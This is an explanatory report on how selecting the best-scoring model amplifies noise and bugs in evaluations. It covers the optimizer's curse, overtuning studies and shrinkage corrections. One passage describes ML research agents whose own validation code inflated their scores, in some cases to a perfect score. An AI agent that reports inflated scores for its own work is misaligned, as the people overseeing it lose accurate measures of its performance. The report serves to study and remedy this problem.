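# How choosing the best-scoring model amplifies flaws in the evaluation

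## Background: why the best score tends to contain the largest error

Model selection is the step in machine learning where a developer chooses which of several trained models, or versions of one program, to keep. Developers usually run them all through the same evaluation and keep the one that scores highest. This mostly works, but evaluations contain errors, so keeping the highest scorer tends to favour models whose scores happened to be too high. The more models a developer compares, the more error the winning score is likely to contain. If the evaluation has a bug that only a few models trigger, the bug can decide which model wins.

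### Two loops

Suppose an engineer at an email company is building a spam filter. The engineer gives a learning algorithm many messages that people have marked as spam or not spam, and the algorithm adjusts the filter's internal numbers until the filter sorts those messages well. This adjustment is the inner loop. Before it starts, the engineer has to choose settings that the algorithm does not adjust, such as how large the filter is, how strongly it reacts to each mistake, and what it does with words it has seen only once. These settings are hyperparameters, and one choice of values for all of them is a configuration. Nobody knows the best configuration in advance, so the engineer trains a filter under one configuration, scores it on messages not used in training, and repeats the process with other configurations. After a hundred rounds, the engineer keeps the filter with the best score.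 This search is the outer loop, and each of the hundred filters is a candidate.

*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length survey, treats this nesting as what distinguishes the problem from ordinary optimization, because evaluating a single point in the outer search requires a complete training run. It also explains why the two loops cannot be merged. Some hyperparameters exist to restrain training, for instance by penalising complicated models. If training could set the penalty, it would always set it to the smallest value available, regardless of the data. The outer loop therefore needs a separate score, computed on data that the inner loop did not use.

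Developers have good reason to search widely for better settings, because the gains can be large. Franceschi and colleagues recount how automated tuning raised the win rate of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, from 50% to 66.5% in games against itself. In another of their examples, a plain logistic regression, once tuned, reached 91.56% accuracy at judging whether product reviews were positive, while a neural network that was then state of the art reached 91.58%.

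### How the search methods pick a winner

Random search is the simplest method. Each trial draws a configuration from a fixed distribution, regardless of earlier results. When the budget runs out, the search returns the incumbent, which is the best-scoring candidate found. According to *ULTHO* (2025), a paper on tuning for reinforcement learning, random search has the greatest advantage over searching a regular grid of settings when only a few of the hyperparameters matter much.

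Bayesian optimization uses earlier results by fitting a statistical model to them. Starting from a handful of scored configurations, the model gives a predicted score and a degree of uncertainty for every untried configuration. An acquisition function then uses both to choose what to try next. A classic one is expected improvement, the average amount by which a configuration would beat the best score so far, with any shortfall counted as zero. A configuration can have a high expected improvement because its predicted score is high or because the prediction is very uncertain. The search trains and scores the chosen configuration, refits the model, and repeats.

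Population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains many models side by side within a single long run. It scores them at intervals, replaces the worst with copies of the best, and slightly changes the copies' hyperparameters before training resumes. The final model is thus the result of many small selections. Users complain that the method is greedy, a problem that *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) connects to how often it replaces models.

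Automated machine learning (AutoML) expands the set of candidates by searching jointly over learning algorithms, data preparation and hyperparameters. *mlr3mbo* (2026), which describes a software package for Bayesian optimization, builds a small system of this kind. One setting selects boosted decision trees, a support vector machine or logistic regression, and choosing either of the first two adds settings specific to that algorithm. The well-known tools differ mainly in how they search. According to *Robustness of AutoML on Dirty Categorical Data* (2026), auto-sklearn uses Bayesian optimization, TPOT and GAMA use genetic programming (which mutates and recombines whole pipelines over generations), and H2O uses random search. Recent systems often combine several strong models into an ensemble instead of keeping a single winner, as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *PSEO*, but their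 own system then searches over ways of building the ensemble, so it still selects by score among possible ensembles.

A researcher can also select the best run without search software, by training the same model from several random starting points, or trying changes by hand, and keeping the run that scored best. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, observes that this practice is common and amounts to taking the maximum of a set of noisy estimates, with the same statistical consequences as any formal search. It can be hard to say how many candidates there were, because the researcher's choice of problem and data may also have depended on earlier results.

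### What a score contains

For any candidate, one can write

**score = true value + noise + flaw**

The true value is how well the candidate will do what the developer wants, which here is to sort customers' mail. Noise is random error that would be different in a fresh evaluation. For example, the test messages may happen to suit this filter, or its training may have had a lucky start. The average noise approaches zero over many evaluations.

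A flaw is an error that recurs every time the evaluation is run. Suppose the script that scores the filters drops any message on which a filter gives no verdict within one second, and computes accuracy on the rest. A configuration that makes the filter stall on long, difficult messages will then score higher than it should, both on a rerun and on a new batch of mail. Other flaws lower a score just as reliably, such as a wrong label that marks a correct answer as an error.

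*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses a two-part version of the same equation, in which the measure equals the goal plus a single "discrepancy". That is enough for many purposes, but this report splits the discrepancy into noise and flaws because they respond quite differently to the usual remedies, even though they look identical in any one score.

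Errors affect selection only when they differ from one candidate to the next. If all candidates share an error, as when unusually easy test messages make every filter score a little too high, the ranking stays the same.

### The optimizer's curse

Noise alone is enough to make the winner's score misleading. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about decision analysis. A consultant, for example, might estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler claim that a manager who follows such advice will be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average).

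The first example in their paper (reproduced in Ben-Haim, 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*) has three options that are all worth exactly zero. The analyst's estimate of each is a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. Each estimate is right on average, but the analyst reports only the highest of the three, which averages 0.85. A manager who relies on that estimate therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten.

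The proof takes one line. Let *k* be the candidate with the highest score and *m* the candidate with the highest true value. Then

score(*k*) − true(*k*) ≥ score(*k*) − true(*m*) ≥ score(*m*) − true(*m*)

The first step holds because no candidate has a higher true value than *m*, and the second because no candidate has a higher score than *k*. The noise does not affect which candidate is *m*, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the winner's overestimate, must therefore average zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes in its own version of the argument that this bias is zero only if the scores are certain to identify the best option.

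Expected disappointment is greatest when the three options are equal, because then no choice is better than another, however the estimates turn out. Smith and Winkler also spread the true values out, to −Δ, 0 and +Δ, and found that the disappointment shrinks as the gap Δ grows. Their 2007 correction traced errors in the published figures for these gaps to the simulation. At a gap of one standard deviation, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published. The 0.85 for equal options is unchanged. At a gap of two standard deviations, the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time and should still expect to overestimate the chosen option's value by 0.21. Candidates in a long hyperparameter search are often close together, so their expected disappointment is near the high end of this range.

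*The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026), a blog post, explains that if all the scores are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the candidates, the one with the highest score is still the best bet, but it is a mistake to take that score as an accurate estimate. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, in which the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs. When some scores are noisier than others, the choice itself can also be worse, because a mediocre candidate with a very noisy score is more likely to rank first. Statisticians correct for both problems by shrinkage, which pulls noisy scores toward the average of their group.

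The winner's score can be too high relative to the best true value among the candidates or relative to the winner's own true value. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, separates these two gaps. The second is never smaller than the first, since the winner may not be the best candidate. A developer about to release a model should care about the second, because it is how far the model will fall short of its score for users.

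Van Hasselt reports an example of this bias from machine learning. In 2006, Varma and Simon tuned a support vector machine on an artificial problem where its actual error rate was 50%, no better than chance. The estimated error rate for the best configuration was 41.7%, so anyone who looked only at that estimate would have wrongly concluded that the machine had learned something.

The largest error grows with the number of candidates, but more and more slowly. If *N* candidates have the same true value and independent normal noise, the average largest error is the expected maximum of *N* normal draws. This is about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100, and 3.2 for 1,000. No simple exact formula exists, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares many ways of computing it, and *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability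 density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a compact approximation, (0.2069 ln ln *N* + 0.942)⁴, for samples of up to a hundred million.

The expected maximum grows slowly with *N* and never exceeds √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations, which is 2.1, 3.0 and 3.7 for *N* = 10, 100 and 1,000. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) includes a short proof. For any positive number δ, the exponential of δ times the largest draw is at most the sum of the exponentials of δ times every draw. Taking averages and then logarithms bounds the expected maximum by (ln *N*)/δ + δ/2, and choosing δ to minimize this bound gives the formula. The bound is loose for small searches, but the proof doesn't assume that the draws are independent, so it covers candidates that share test data.

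The bias is usually smaller when the candidates' estimates share the same errors. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst picks an option with such an estimate. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the chosen estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, so the bias disappears. Scoring all candidates on the same test messages provides part of this benefit.

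### A rare bug in a large search

Suppose that one configuration in a hundred triggers a bug in the evaluation, that the bug adds 5 standard deviations of noise to the score, and that the candidates are otherwise equally good. A developer who picks one configuration at random and trains it has a 1% chance of triggering the bug, a risk most developers would accept.

If the developer tries *N* random configurations and keeps the best, the chance that at least one of them triggers the bug is 1 − 0.99^*N*. That is just under 10% for a search of 10, 63% for a search of 100, and 99% for a search of 500.

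If errors are normally distributed, such a candidate wins about 99% of the time in a pool of 100. The luckiest of the 99 candidates without the bug has an error of about 2.5 standard deviations, whereas the candidate with the bug starts from 5 and adds its own noise. With a bug worth 3 standard deviations, the candidate would win about two-thirds of the time. With a bug worth 1, it would win about 8% of the time, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

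So a defect that affects 1% of configurations determines the winner in most searches of a hundred configurations and in nearly all searches of five hundred. If the bug affects configurations regardless of their quality, the developer has paid for hundreds of training runs and effectively picked a model at random. Selection favours errors that raise scores, so an equally common bug that subtracted 5 standard deviations would hardly matter. It would remove about one candidate in a hundred from contention, and nobody would notice.

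Franceschi and colleagues use the same formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, to explain why random search works so well. If good configurations fill a fraction *p* of the search space, the formula gives the chance that *K* random draws include at least one of them. With an eighth of the space good, 23 draws give a 95% chance. Because the chance depends only on *p* and *K*, the same reasoning holds for any small region, including one where the evaluation is broken. If that region fills 1% of the space, a 95% chance of hitting it takes 299 draws, which many automated searches easily exceed.

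These figures assume that draws are independent, but in the guided methods they are not. Bayesian optimization could take longer than random search to find the buggy region if early scores lead it elsewhere. But after one inflated score, its statistical model predicts high scores nearby, and the search spends more of its trials there. Population-based training goes further by copying the affected model over the others. With either method, one trial that hits the bug would probably lead to others.

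Averaging *n* independent evaluations divides the standard deviation of the noise by √*n*, so a hundred evaluations per candidate cut it to a tenth. But the bug affects all hundred evaluations, so averaging leaves its bonus at 5 units. That bonus now equals 50 standard deviations of the noise instead of 5. This removes the small chance that an unaffected candidate would beat the affected one by luck, so averaging makes the wrong result more certain. Averaging does rank the unaffected candidates more accurately relative to each other, and one of them can still win if its true value is better than the affected candidate's by more than the bonus.

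A developer with a fixed budget of 1,000 evaluations could score 1,000 equally good candidates once each, or 100 candidates ten times each. The expected error from noise in the winning score is 3.2 under the first plan and about 0.8 under the second. The chance of encountering the bug also falls, from near certainty to 63%, but only because there are fewer candidates, not because each is scored repeatedly.

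Scoring the winner once more on fresh data has the same limit. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that if a developer chooses a model using one set of unbiased estimates and then takes the winner's value from a second, independent set, that value is right on average. The proof requires the second set to be unbiased too, which it isn't if the new messages pass through the same faulty scoring script. To expose the flaw, the second test must differ from the first in the broken part, and the developer generally doesn't know which part that is.

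Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to El-Mhamdi and Hoang, whether this is true depends on how often very large errors occur. If the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is normally distributed and independent of the goal, the law has little effect, because the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options falls toward zero extremely slowly. If the discrepancy follows a power law, huge errors are still rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. The correlation among the top-scoring options can then turn negative, in which case selecting more strictly gives worse results. Their rule of thumb for such thick-tailed cases is that when the measure and the goal have an overall correlation of 0.9, it can be counterproductive to be more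 selective than the top 49%. Safely selecting the top 1%, equivalent to keeping one candidate in a hundred, would require a correlation of 0.99995.

The rare bug's bonus never exceeds 5, so it doesn't strictly follow a power law. In a search of a few hundred candidates, it still has much the same effect, because nearly all the highest scores include it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which approaches the problem from AI theory, makes a similar distinction. Its "regressional" form of Goodhart's law arises wherever a measure and a goal correlate imperfectly, and Bayesian statistics can deal with it. In the "extremal" form, strong selection reaches options unlike those on which the correlation was observed, and the problem is hard to foresee from past data.

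Both the bug calculation and most of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results assume that errors are unrelated to quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. When the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, selecting on the measure still improves the goal, whether or not the two are related. But the paper also constructs a case where the discrepancy is thick-tailed and tends to be larger where the goal is smaller. In that case, the expected value of the goal falls toward its minimum as selection gets stricter. The script that drops unanswered messages is somewhat similar, because a filter that stalls on more of the difficult mail scores higher but is worse at sorting mail.

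## Hyperparameter search on noisy validation scores

Ordinary hyperparameter search is the simplest setting for measuring the effect of selection, because the scores are usually noisy but free of bugs. The developer divides the data into a training set, a validation set that supplies the scores, and a test set that the search never uses. If the test set is large, a model's test score is close to its true performance, so researchers can compare it with the validation score as the search proceeds.

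Most searches score every configuration on the same validation set, so a configuration that happens to suit those examples will score well on them again in a rerun. This error in its score disappears only when it is tested on fresh examples.

### An early demonstration

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that a search can make a model worse while its validation score keeps improving. They generated a thousand datasets of 64 points each from a known distribution, so they could compute every model's true error. On each dataset they tuned a kernel classifier, which labels a new point by its similarity to the training points. The score came from four-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into four parts, trains on three, scores on the fourth, and averages the results after each part has been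 scored once. On average, the cross-validation error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because further tuning only fitted random quirks of the 64 points.

They also compared two versions of the classifier on 13 standard datasets. The simple version has one similarity scale for all features, and the flexible version has a separate scale for each. With perfect tuning, the flexible version would do at least as well as the simple one, because it can set all its scales equal. In practice, the simple version had significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, and the flexible version was clearly better on only one. On the heart dataset, which has 170 training examples and 13 features, the simple version misclassified 16.7% of test cases and the flexible version 22.8%, even though the flexible version had the better validation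 score. The flexible version had 14 hyperparameters to tune instead of two, which gave it many more ways to fit the noise in that score.

Statisticians often recommend cross-validation because it is nearly unbiased. Cawley and Talbot argue that low variance matters at least as much when choosing a model. If a score is too pessimistic by the same amount for every configuration, the best configuration still ranks first. But if the score varies widely from sample to sample, a worse configuration often ranks first, even when the score is right on average.

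### Defining overtuning

Fifteen years later, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, gave the effect a formal definition and measured how common it is. Write val(*t*) for the validation error of the incumbent after *t* trials, and test(*t*) for its true error. Lower is better for both. Then:

- **Meta-overfitting** is test(*t*) − val(*t*), the amount by which the incumbent's score flatters it.
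- **Overtuning** is test(*t*) minus the lowest true error of any incumbent so far, including the current one.
- **Relative overtuning** is overtuning divided by the largest improvement in true error that any incumbent achieved over the first configuration.
- **Test regret** is test(*t*) minus the lowest true error of any configuration tried, whether or not it was ever the incumbent.

For example, a search might start from a configuration with a true error of 0.30, reach an incumbent with 0.20, and then move to a final one with 0.22 because its validation error is only 0.18. Meta-overfitting is 0.04 and overtuning is 0.02. The best improvement was 0.10, so relative overtuning is 0.2, meaning that the search lost a fifth of its gains. At a relative overtuning of 1, the search has lost all its gains, and above 1 the final configuration is worse than the first.

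Overtuning cannot occur without some meta-overfitting, because if scores were exact, a better score would always mean a better model. Meta-overfitting can occur without overtuning, however. If two successive incumbents have validation errors of 0.30 and 0.20 and true errors of 0.40 and 0.35, both scores are too optimistic, but the search still moved to the better model. Schneider and colleagues therefore regard overtuning as the real concern in a search, because the validation score is mainly used to rank configurations. Meta-overfitting also matters to a developer who quotes the winning score to customers.

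Neither measure can show which of two search methods is better. A search that tries only one configuration can't overtune, but in an example from Schneider and colleagues, such a search ends with a true error of 0.35. A ten-trial search does much better even though it overtunes, ending at 0.22 after discarding an incumbent with a true error of 0.20.

### How often it happens

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven public collections of search runs that recorded both validation and test results. One collection came from *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024). All the runs used either random search or a fixed grid of configurations, which the researchers could shuffle to imitate random search.

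| Collection | What the runs tuned | Datasets or tasks | Configurations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet | Small neural networks | 4 | 62,208 |
| LCBench | Neural networks | 35 | 2,000 |
| WDTB | Tree-based models and neural networks | 45 | about 400 |
| TabZilla | About 20 kinds of model | 176 | about 29 |
| TabRepo | Trees, neural networks and simpler models | 175 | 30 or more |
| Reshuffling | Four kinds of model | 10 | 500 |
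| PD1 | Large neural networks | 18 | 1,300 or more |

About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and in 70% the relative overtuning was below 0.1. In about 10% it was above 1, which means the search ended with a worse model than the first one it tried.

These percentages exclude the 38.5% of all runs in which no incumbent improved on the first configuration's test result by at least 0.001, because dividing by such a small improvement would make the ratio meaningless. But the excluded runs include any in which the first configuration was the best incumbent and the search then replaced it with a worse one. The share of all searches that end below their starting point could therefore be higher or lower than 10%.

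The researchers also had to estimate true error from finite test sets. They measured overtuning by comparing the final incumbent's estimated error with the lowest of several estimates, which the optimizer's curse makes too low on average. Some of the mild overtuning in these collections is therefore probably an artefact. This bias would matter less for large losses on large test sets.

In TabRepo and the reshuffling collection, more than half the runs overtuned, and more than 15% did so severely. FCNet has by far the longest searches but almost no overtuning, so a long search is evidently not enough to cause overtuning by itself. Noise in FCNet is presumably small compared with the differences between networks.

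### What raises and lowers the risk

The reshuffling collection varies several factors systematically, so Schneider and colleagues used 14,400 of its runs to estimate the effect of each. They fitted one statistical model to the odds that a run shows any overtuning, and another to the size of the relative overtuning in runs that show it. The models' coefficients convert to the following multipliers.

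| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Size when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples instead of 500 | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of one holdout split | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| Five-fold cross-validation repeated five times instead of one holdout split | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | × 1.25 | × 0.46 |
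| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
| Neural network instead of a linear model | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
| XGBoost instead of a linear model | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
| CatBoost instead of a linear model | × 5.0 | × 15 |

A holdout split here means training on 80% of the data and scoring once on the other 20%. More data and more thorough validation both help, as expected if noise is the cause. Repeated cross-validation takes much more compute than holdout, though, because it trains 25 models per configuration instead of one.

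Overtuning was more frequent but smaller with log loss and ROC AUC than with accuracy. Log loss penalises a model for giving a low probability to the correct answer, and ROC AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The difference is probably because accuracy is coarse. With 500 examples, the holdout set has 100, so accuracy can take only 101 values and many configurations tie. The incumbent therefore changes less often, and each change is riskier.

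XGBoost and CatBoost, two popular programs for building boosted decision trees, do badly in this table. But in WDTB and TabZilla, boosted trees were fairly resistant to overtuning and neural networks overtuned more, so the ranking of learners probably differs between collections.

Longer searches overtuned more, but the effect levelled off. In the fitted model, the odds of overtuning peak after roughly 380 of the 500 trials, at a little over twice their initial level. Probability explains much of the levelling off. In a random search without ties, trial number *t* has a 1/*t* chance of setting a new record, so a search of 500 trials has only about seven incumbents on average. Doubling its length adds about 0.7 more, so there are few further chances for a worse configuration to replace the incumbent.

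### Is Bayesian optimization worse than random search?

Bayesian optimization concentrates on configurations like those that scored well before, so it might overfit to noise in the scores more than random search does. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025), in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, tested this on 64 datasets, running each method 100 times per dataset for 250 trials. They divided meta-overfitting into selection-based overfitting, which comes from keeping the best of many noisy scores and occurs in every search, and adaptive overfitting, which comes from using earlier scores to decide what to try next.

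To isolate the part of the gap between validation and test results that comes from adapting to earlier scores, they averaged the gap over every configuration proposed at a given trial number, whether or not it scored well. For random search, this average should stay near zero because the draws ignore earlier scores. For Bayesian optimization, it rose as the search went on. On the adult dataset, the validation scores of the last proposals were about 0.8 percentage points too high with a single validation set and 0.5 points too high with ten-fold cross-validation. The upward trend was statistically significant on 25 of 29 datasets with two classes and 16 of 19 with more than two, but on only 3 of 16 regression datasets, where the model predicts a number.

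The final winners' scores were further off because they contain both kinds of error. With a single validation set, the configuration that Bayesian optimization chose had a validation accuracy averaging 3.3 points above its test accuracy for two-class problems and 2.9 points above for the others. As the validation set grew, the overestimate shrank for both methods, but much faster for random search. On the adult dataset, with 100 validation examples, the overestimate was 1.1 times as large under Bayesian optimization as under random search, and with 5,000 it was 3.3 times as large. Even so, the models that Bayesian optimization found did slightly better on the test set.

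These results are compatible because meta-overfitting is the gap between validation and test accuracy. If random search returns a model with 86% validation accuracy and 85% test accuracy, and Bayesian optimization returns one with 88% and 86%, the second gap is twice as large but the second model is still better. One of its two extra points of validation accuracy carries over to the test set.

Schneider and colleagues also found mixed results when they measured overtuning. They compared random search with two Bayesian optimization programs, HEBO and SMAC3, over 250 trials. Compared with random search, the odds of any overtuning were about 9% higher with HEBO and 21% higher with SMAC3, but where overtuning occurred, it was about a quarter smaller. They suggest that Bayesian optimization is better at finding configurations that are good on both validation and test data, and that its statistical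 model may smooth out some of the noise. The results may also arise partly because a guided search spends its later trials among similarly good configurations. Noise can easily change the ranking of such configurations, but choosing the wrong one makes little difference to performance.

HEBO also had slightly lower test regret than random search, while SMAC3 showed no clear difference. This is weak evidence about the quality of the final models, because regret compares the configuration a search chose only with the others it tried. Schröder and colleagues' direct comparison of test accuracy is the better reason to keep using Bayesian optimization. But the best validation score from Bayesian optimization deserves more suspicion than the best from random search.

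The adaptive effect isn't always visible. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) tracked validation and test regret for several search methods over 200 trials. The two declined together, with only small gaps late in the search, and no method overfitted enough to need early stopping. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) examined tuning on the same data that supplies the final reported result, which textbooks forbid. This inflated the results significantly on every benchmark, but the gain was mild compared with the variation between data splits, and the same configuration often won on both the validation and the test set. The paper encourages researchers to report such tuning openly. Disclosure would help readers interpret a single result, but a model tuned on the test set would still have an unfair advantage in a comparison with one tuned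 on a validation set.

### Changing the split for every configuration

Developers usually score all configurations on the same split so that shared errors cancel out in the ranking. Nagler and colleagues found that drawing a new random split for each configuration can still produce a better final model.

Their analysis starts from the covariance between the errors of two configurations. Holdout gains the most from reshuffling, because drawing a new split for each configuration multiplies that covariance by the fraction of data used for validation, so with an 80/20 split it falls to a fifth. With ordinary cross-validation, reshuffling changes almost nothing in large samples, because every example is used for validation exactly once however the data are split.

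Whether less correlation helps depends on the problem. If the noise raises or lowers the error of every hyperparameter setting by about the same amount, the best settings still score best, and a search on a fixed split will find them. Reshuffling would only make the settings harder to compare. But if the noise varies across regions of the hyperparameter space, a fixed split can make all the settings near the best one look bad at once, so that the search picks a setting somewhere else. With reshuffling, each of these settings is scored on a different split, and at least one of them will probably score well.

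Reshuffling helps most when the valley is wide and flat, since many settings are then nearly as good as the best. Nagler and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 10,000 repetitions per case. Reshuffling helped when the valley was shallow and the noise only weakly correlated between settings, but hurt when the noise was strongly correlated. In steeper valleys, it began to hurt at weaker correlations. In their experiments on real data, reshuffled holdout often matched five-fold cross-validation, which trains five times as many models.

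Schneider and colleagues' reanalysis found that reshuffling made overtuning very slightly more common and larger over all settings in the collection. For holdout with ROC AUC, however, it reduced both the odds and the size of overtuning by about a quarter and lowered test regret by 0.006, while meta-overfitting rose by 0.055. Reshuffling thus produced better models there but more misleading scores, as one would expect when the errors become more independent.

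Two other remedies did less well. Schneider and colleagues tried a rule that ends a Bayesian search once the plausible remaining improvement is smaller than the noise in the scores. The rule lowered the odds of overtuning by about 40%, but the final model did worse on test data nearly as often as it did better, because some searches stopped before finding a good configuration. They also cite a 2018 thesis by Lévesque, who found that reserving a separate set of data for the final choice made results worse because it left less data for the search. Lévesque did get better results by choosing the winner with the search's statistical model instead of by raw score.

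### Agents that run machine-learning experiments

AI agents now carry out this kind of search over whole programs. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) studied agents on 22 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past Kaggle data-science contests. A language model drafts a program that trains a model, then debugs and improves the program for up to 24 hours. Each program gets a validation score from five-fold cross-validation, and the agent submits the one with the best score. The agent succeeds if its submission's result on the hidden test set would have earned a medal in the original contest.

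For one of these agents, the medal rate implied by its validation scores kept rising through the 24 hours, while its actual medal rate levelled off and then slipped slightly. When an oracle used test scores to choose among the programs that each search had already produced, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. The loss from the final choice is therefore considerable, given that the best agents had medal rates of about 47%.

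They also let test scores guide the entire search. This gave no further benefit to the agents that used tree search or evolutionary search, so almost all of their loss came from the final choice. For the simpler agents, which always worked on the current best program, the final choice accounted for more than 60% of the loss. The agents had usually found better programs than the ones they submitted.

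Part of the oracle's advantage comes from lucky test results, because it chooses the program with the highest test score, and that same score then decides whether the program wins a medal. The same objection applies to a remedy that Toledo and colleagues propose, which is to submit the three programs with the best validation scores and count the best test result. This added about 10 points, but a developer who can deploy only one program would recover less.

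A year later, much of the same team suspected that the agents' scores were at fault (*AIRA2*; Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). In the earlier set-up, every program chose its own validation split and reported its own score. Before the search begins, AIRA2 instead sets aside one tenth of the labelled data to score programs during the search and another tenth to choose the winner. The agents can't see these labels, and separate code computes every score. On 30 MLE-bench tasks, agents with this protocol ranked on average at the 71.8th percentile of the contests after 24 hours and the 76.0th after 72 hours. Without it, they ranked at the 56.8th and then the 56.3rd, so two more days of search did not improve their ranking.

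With fixed scoring, test results kept improving, and it hardly mattered whether the winner was chosen using the scores that had guided the search or the untouched data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy, inconsistent evaluation caused the earlier decline and that the agents had not memorised the validation data, though they allow that memorisation could become a problem with more computing power.

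The conclusion about memorisation is convincing, but the case that noise is the whole explanation is weaker. According to Nagler and colleagues' theory, changing the split from one candidate to the next should make little difference under five-fold cross-validation, which was the agents' standard method. The new protocol also removed the agents' control of the scoring code. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show how much each contributed. Some of the old scores were wrong because of bugs, not luck. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe programs whose faulty validation code produced a perfect score on any split. No later program can beat a perfect score, so one such bug is enough to end a search's progress.

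## Correcting the winner's score: shrinkage and its limits

After a search ends, the developer can correct the scores for noise by shrinkage, which pulls each score toward the group average and pulls noisier scores further. The correction gives a more realistic score for the winner and sometimes changes which model wins. It does very little to correct for a bug that raises a score every time.

### The formula

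Suppose that the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *t*, and that each score adds normal noise with standard deviation *s*. Once a candidate has a score, the probability that its true value is *v* is proportional to

exp[−(*v* − *m*)²/2*t*²] × exp[−(score − *v*)²/2*s*²]

The first factor reflects how common candidates of quality *v* are, and the second how often such a candidate would get this score. The product is another normal curve, so its peak is also its mean. At the peak, the derivative of the exponent is zero, which gives (*v* − *m*)/*t*² = (score − *v*)/*s*². Solving for *v* gives the corrected score:

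**corrected score = *m* + [*t*²/(*t*² + *s*²)] × (score − *m*)**

The fraction in brackets is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. It is close to 1 when the noise is small compared with those differences and close to 0 when the noise is much larger.

Suppose a set of spam filters has *m* = 0.70 and *t* = 0.02, and every score has noise of 0.02. The fraction is then one half, so a score of 0.77 becomes 0.735 and a score of 0.76 becomes 0.73. When the noise is equal, the ranking never changes, because the same increasing function applies to every score. The developer therefore picks the same filter but reports a lower estimate of its performance. In a search of 100 of these filters, the winner would score about 0.771 on average and have an average true value of about 0.735, which matches the formula.

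An unbiased score becomes biased when a developer picks it for being the highest, but the corrected score does not. Kessler explains why in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, a paper on online experiments at Amazon. The corrected score is the average true value given the observed results. The developer picks the winner using those same results, so the correction already accounts for the information behind the choice. The corrected score is unbiased only on average over many searches, and only if the assumed distribution of true values is right.

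### Estimating the mean and spread

Developers rarely know *m* and *t* in advance. Empirical Bayes methods estimate both from the candidates themselves. The average score estimates *m*. The spread of the scores is too large an estimate of *t*, because noise contributes to it, so Walters, in *Empirical Bayes Methods*, subtracts the noise variance:

*t*² ≈ average of [(score − *m*)² − *s*²]

If the scores of 100 filters have a standard deviation of 0.0283 and noise of 0.02, the variance of the scores is 0.0008. Subtracting the noise variance of 0.0004 leaves 0.0004, and *t* is the square root of that, 0.02. If the subtraction gives zero or a negative number, the scores vary no more than they would from noise alone, and the usual practice is to set *t* to zero and give every candidate the same corrected score. Walters points out that the shrinkage formula has the lowest mean squared error of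 any linear prediction even when the true values are not normally distributed.

The James–Stein estimator reaches nearly the same answer without assuming any distribution of true values. For *k* scores with equal noise, one version multiplies each score's distance from the average by

1 − (*k* − 3)*s*²/(sum of squared distances from the average)

For the 100 filters this is about 0.515, compared with 0.5 from the formula above. James and Stein proved in 1961 that an estimator of this kind has a lower total squared error than the raw averages, whatever the true values are. Efron and Morris applied it and its generalizations to baseball averages, rates of a disease and a problem in statistical testing, and in each case the squared error was less than half that of the raw averages. But the guarantee applies to the total error over all candidates, while a developer cares mostly about the error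 for one candidate. *Valuing Winners*, the paper on randomized experiments, warns that shrinkage can underestimate a candidate that really is far better than the rest.

Tweedie's formula drops the assumption of normal true values but keeps the assumption of normal noise. If *f* is a smooth curve fitted to the histogram of all the scores, and all have the same noise, then

corrected score = score + *s*² × (slope of ln *f* at that score)

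The slope of the histogram is negative above its peak, so the formula lowers high scores. When the true values are normally distributed, the formula reduces to the shrinkage formula. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, which covers genetic studies, stresses that the method requires estimating only the distribution of scores, not that of the true values. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines the formula's use when the largest of many estimates are likely to be too high. The method is harder to apply to a hyperparameter search than to genetics because a search has far fewer scores, and the slope is hardest to estimate at the top of the range, where the winner is.

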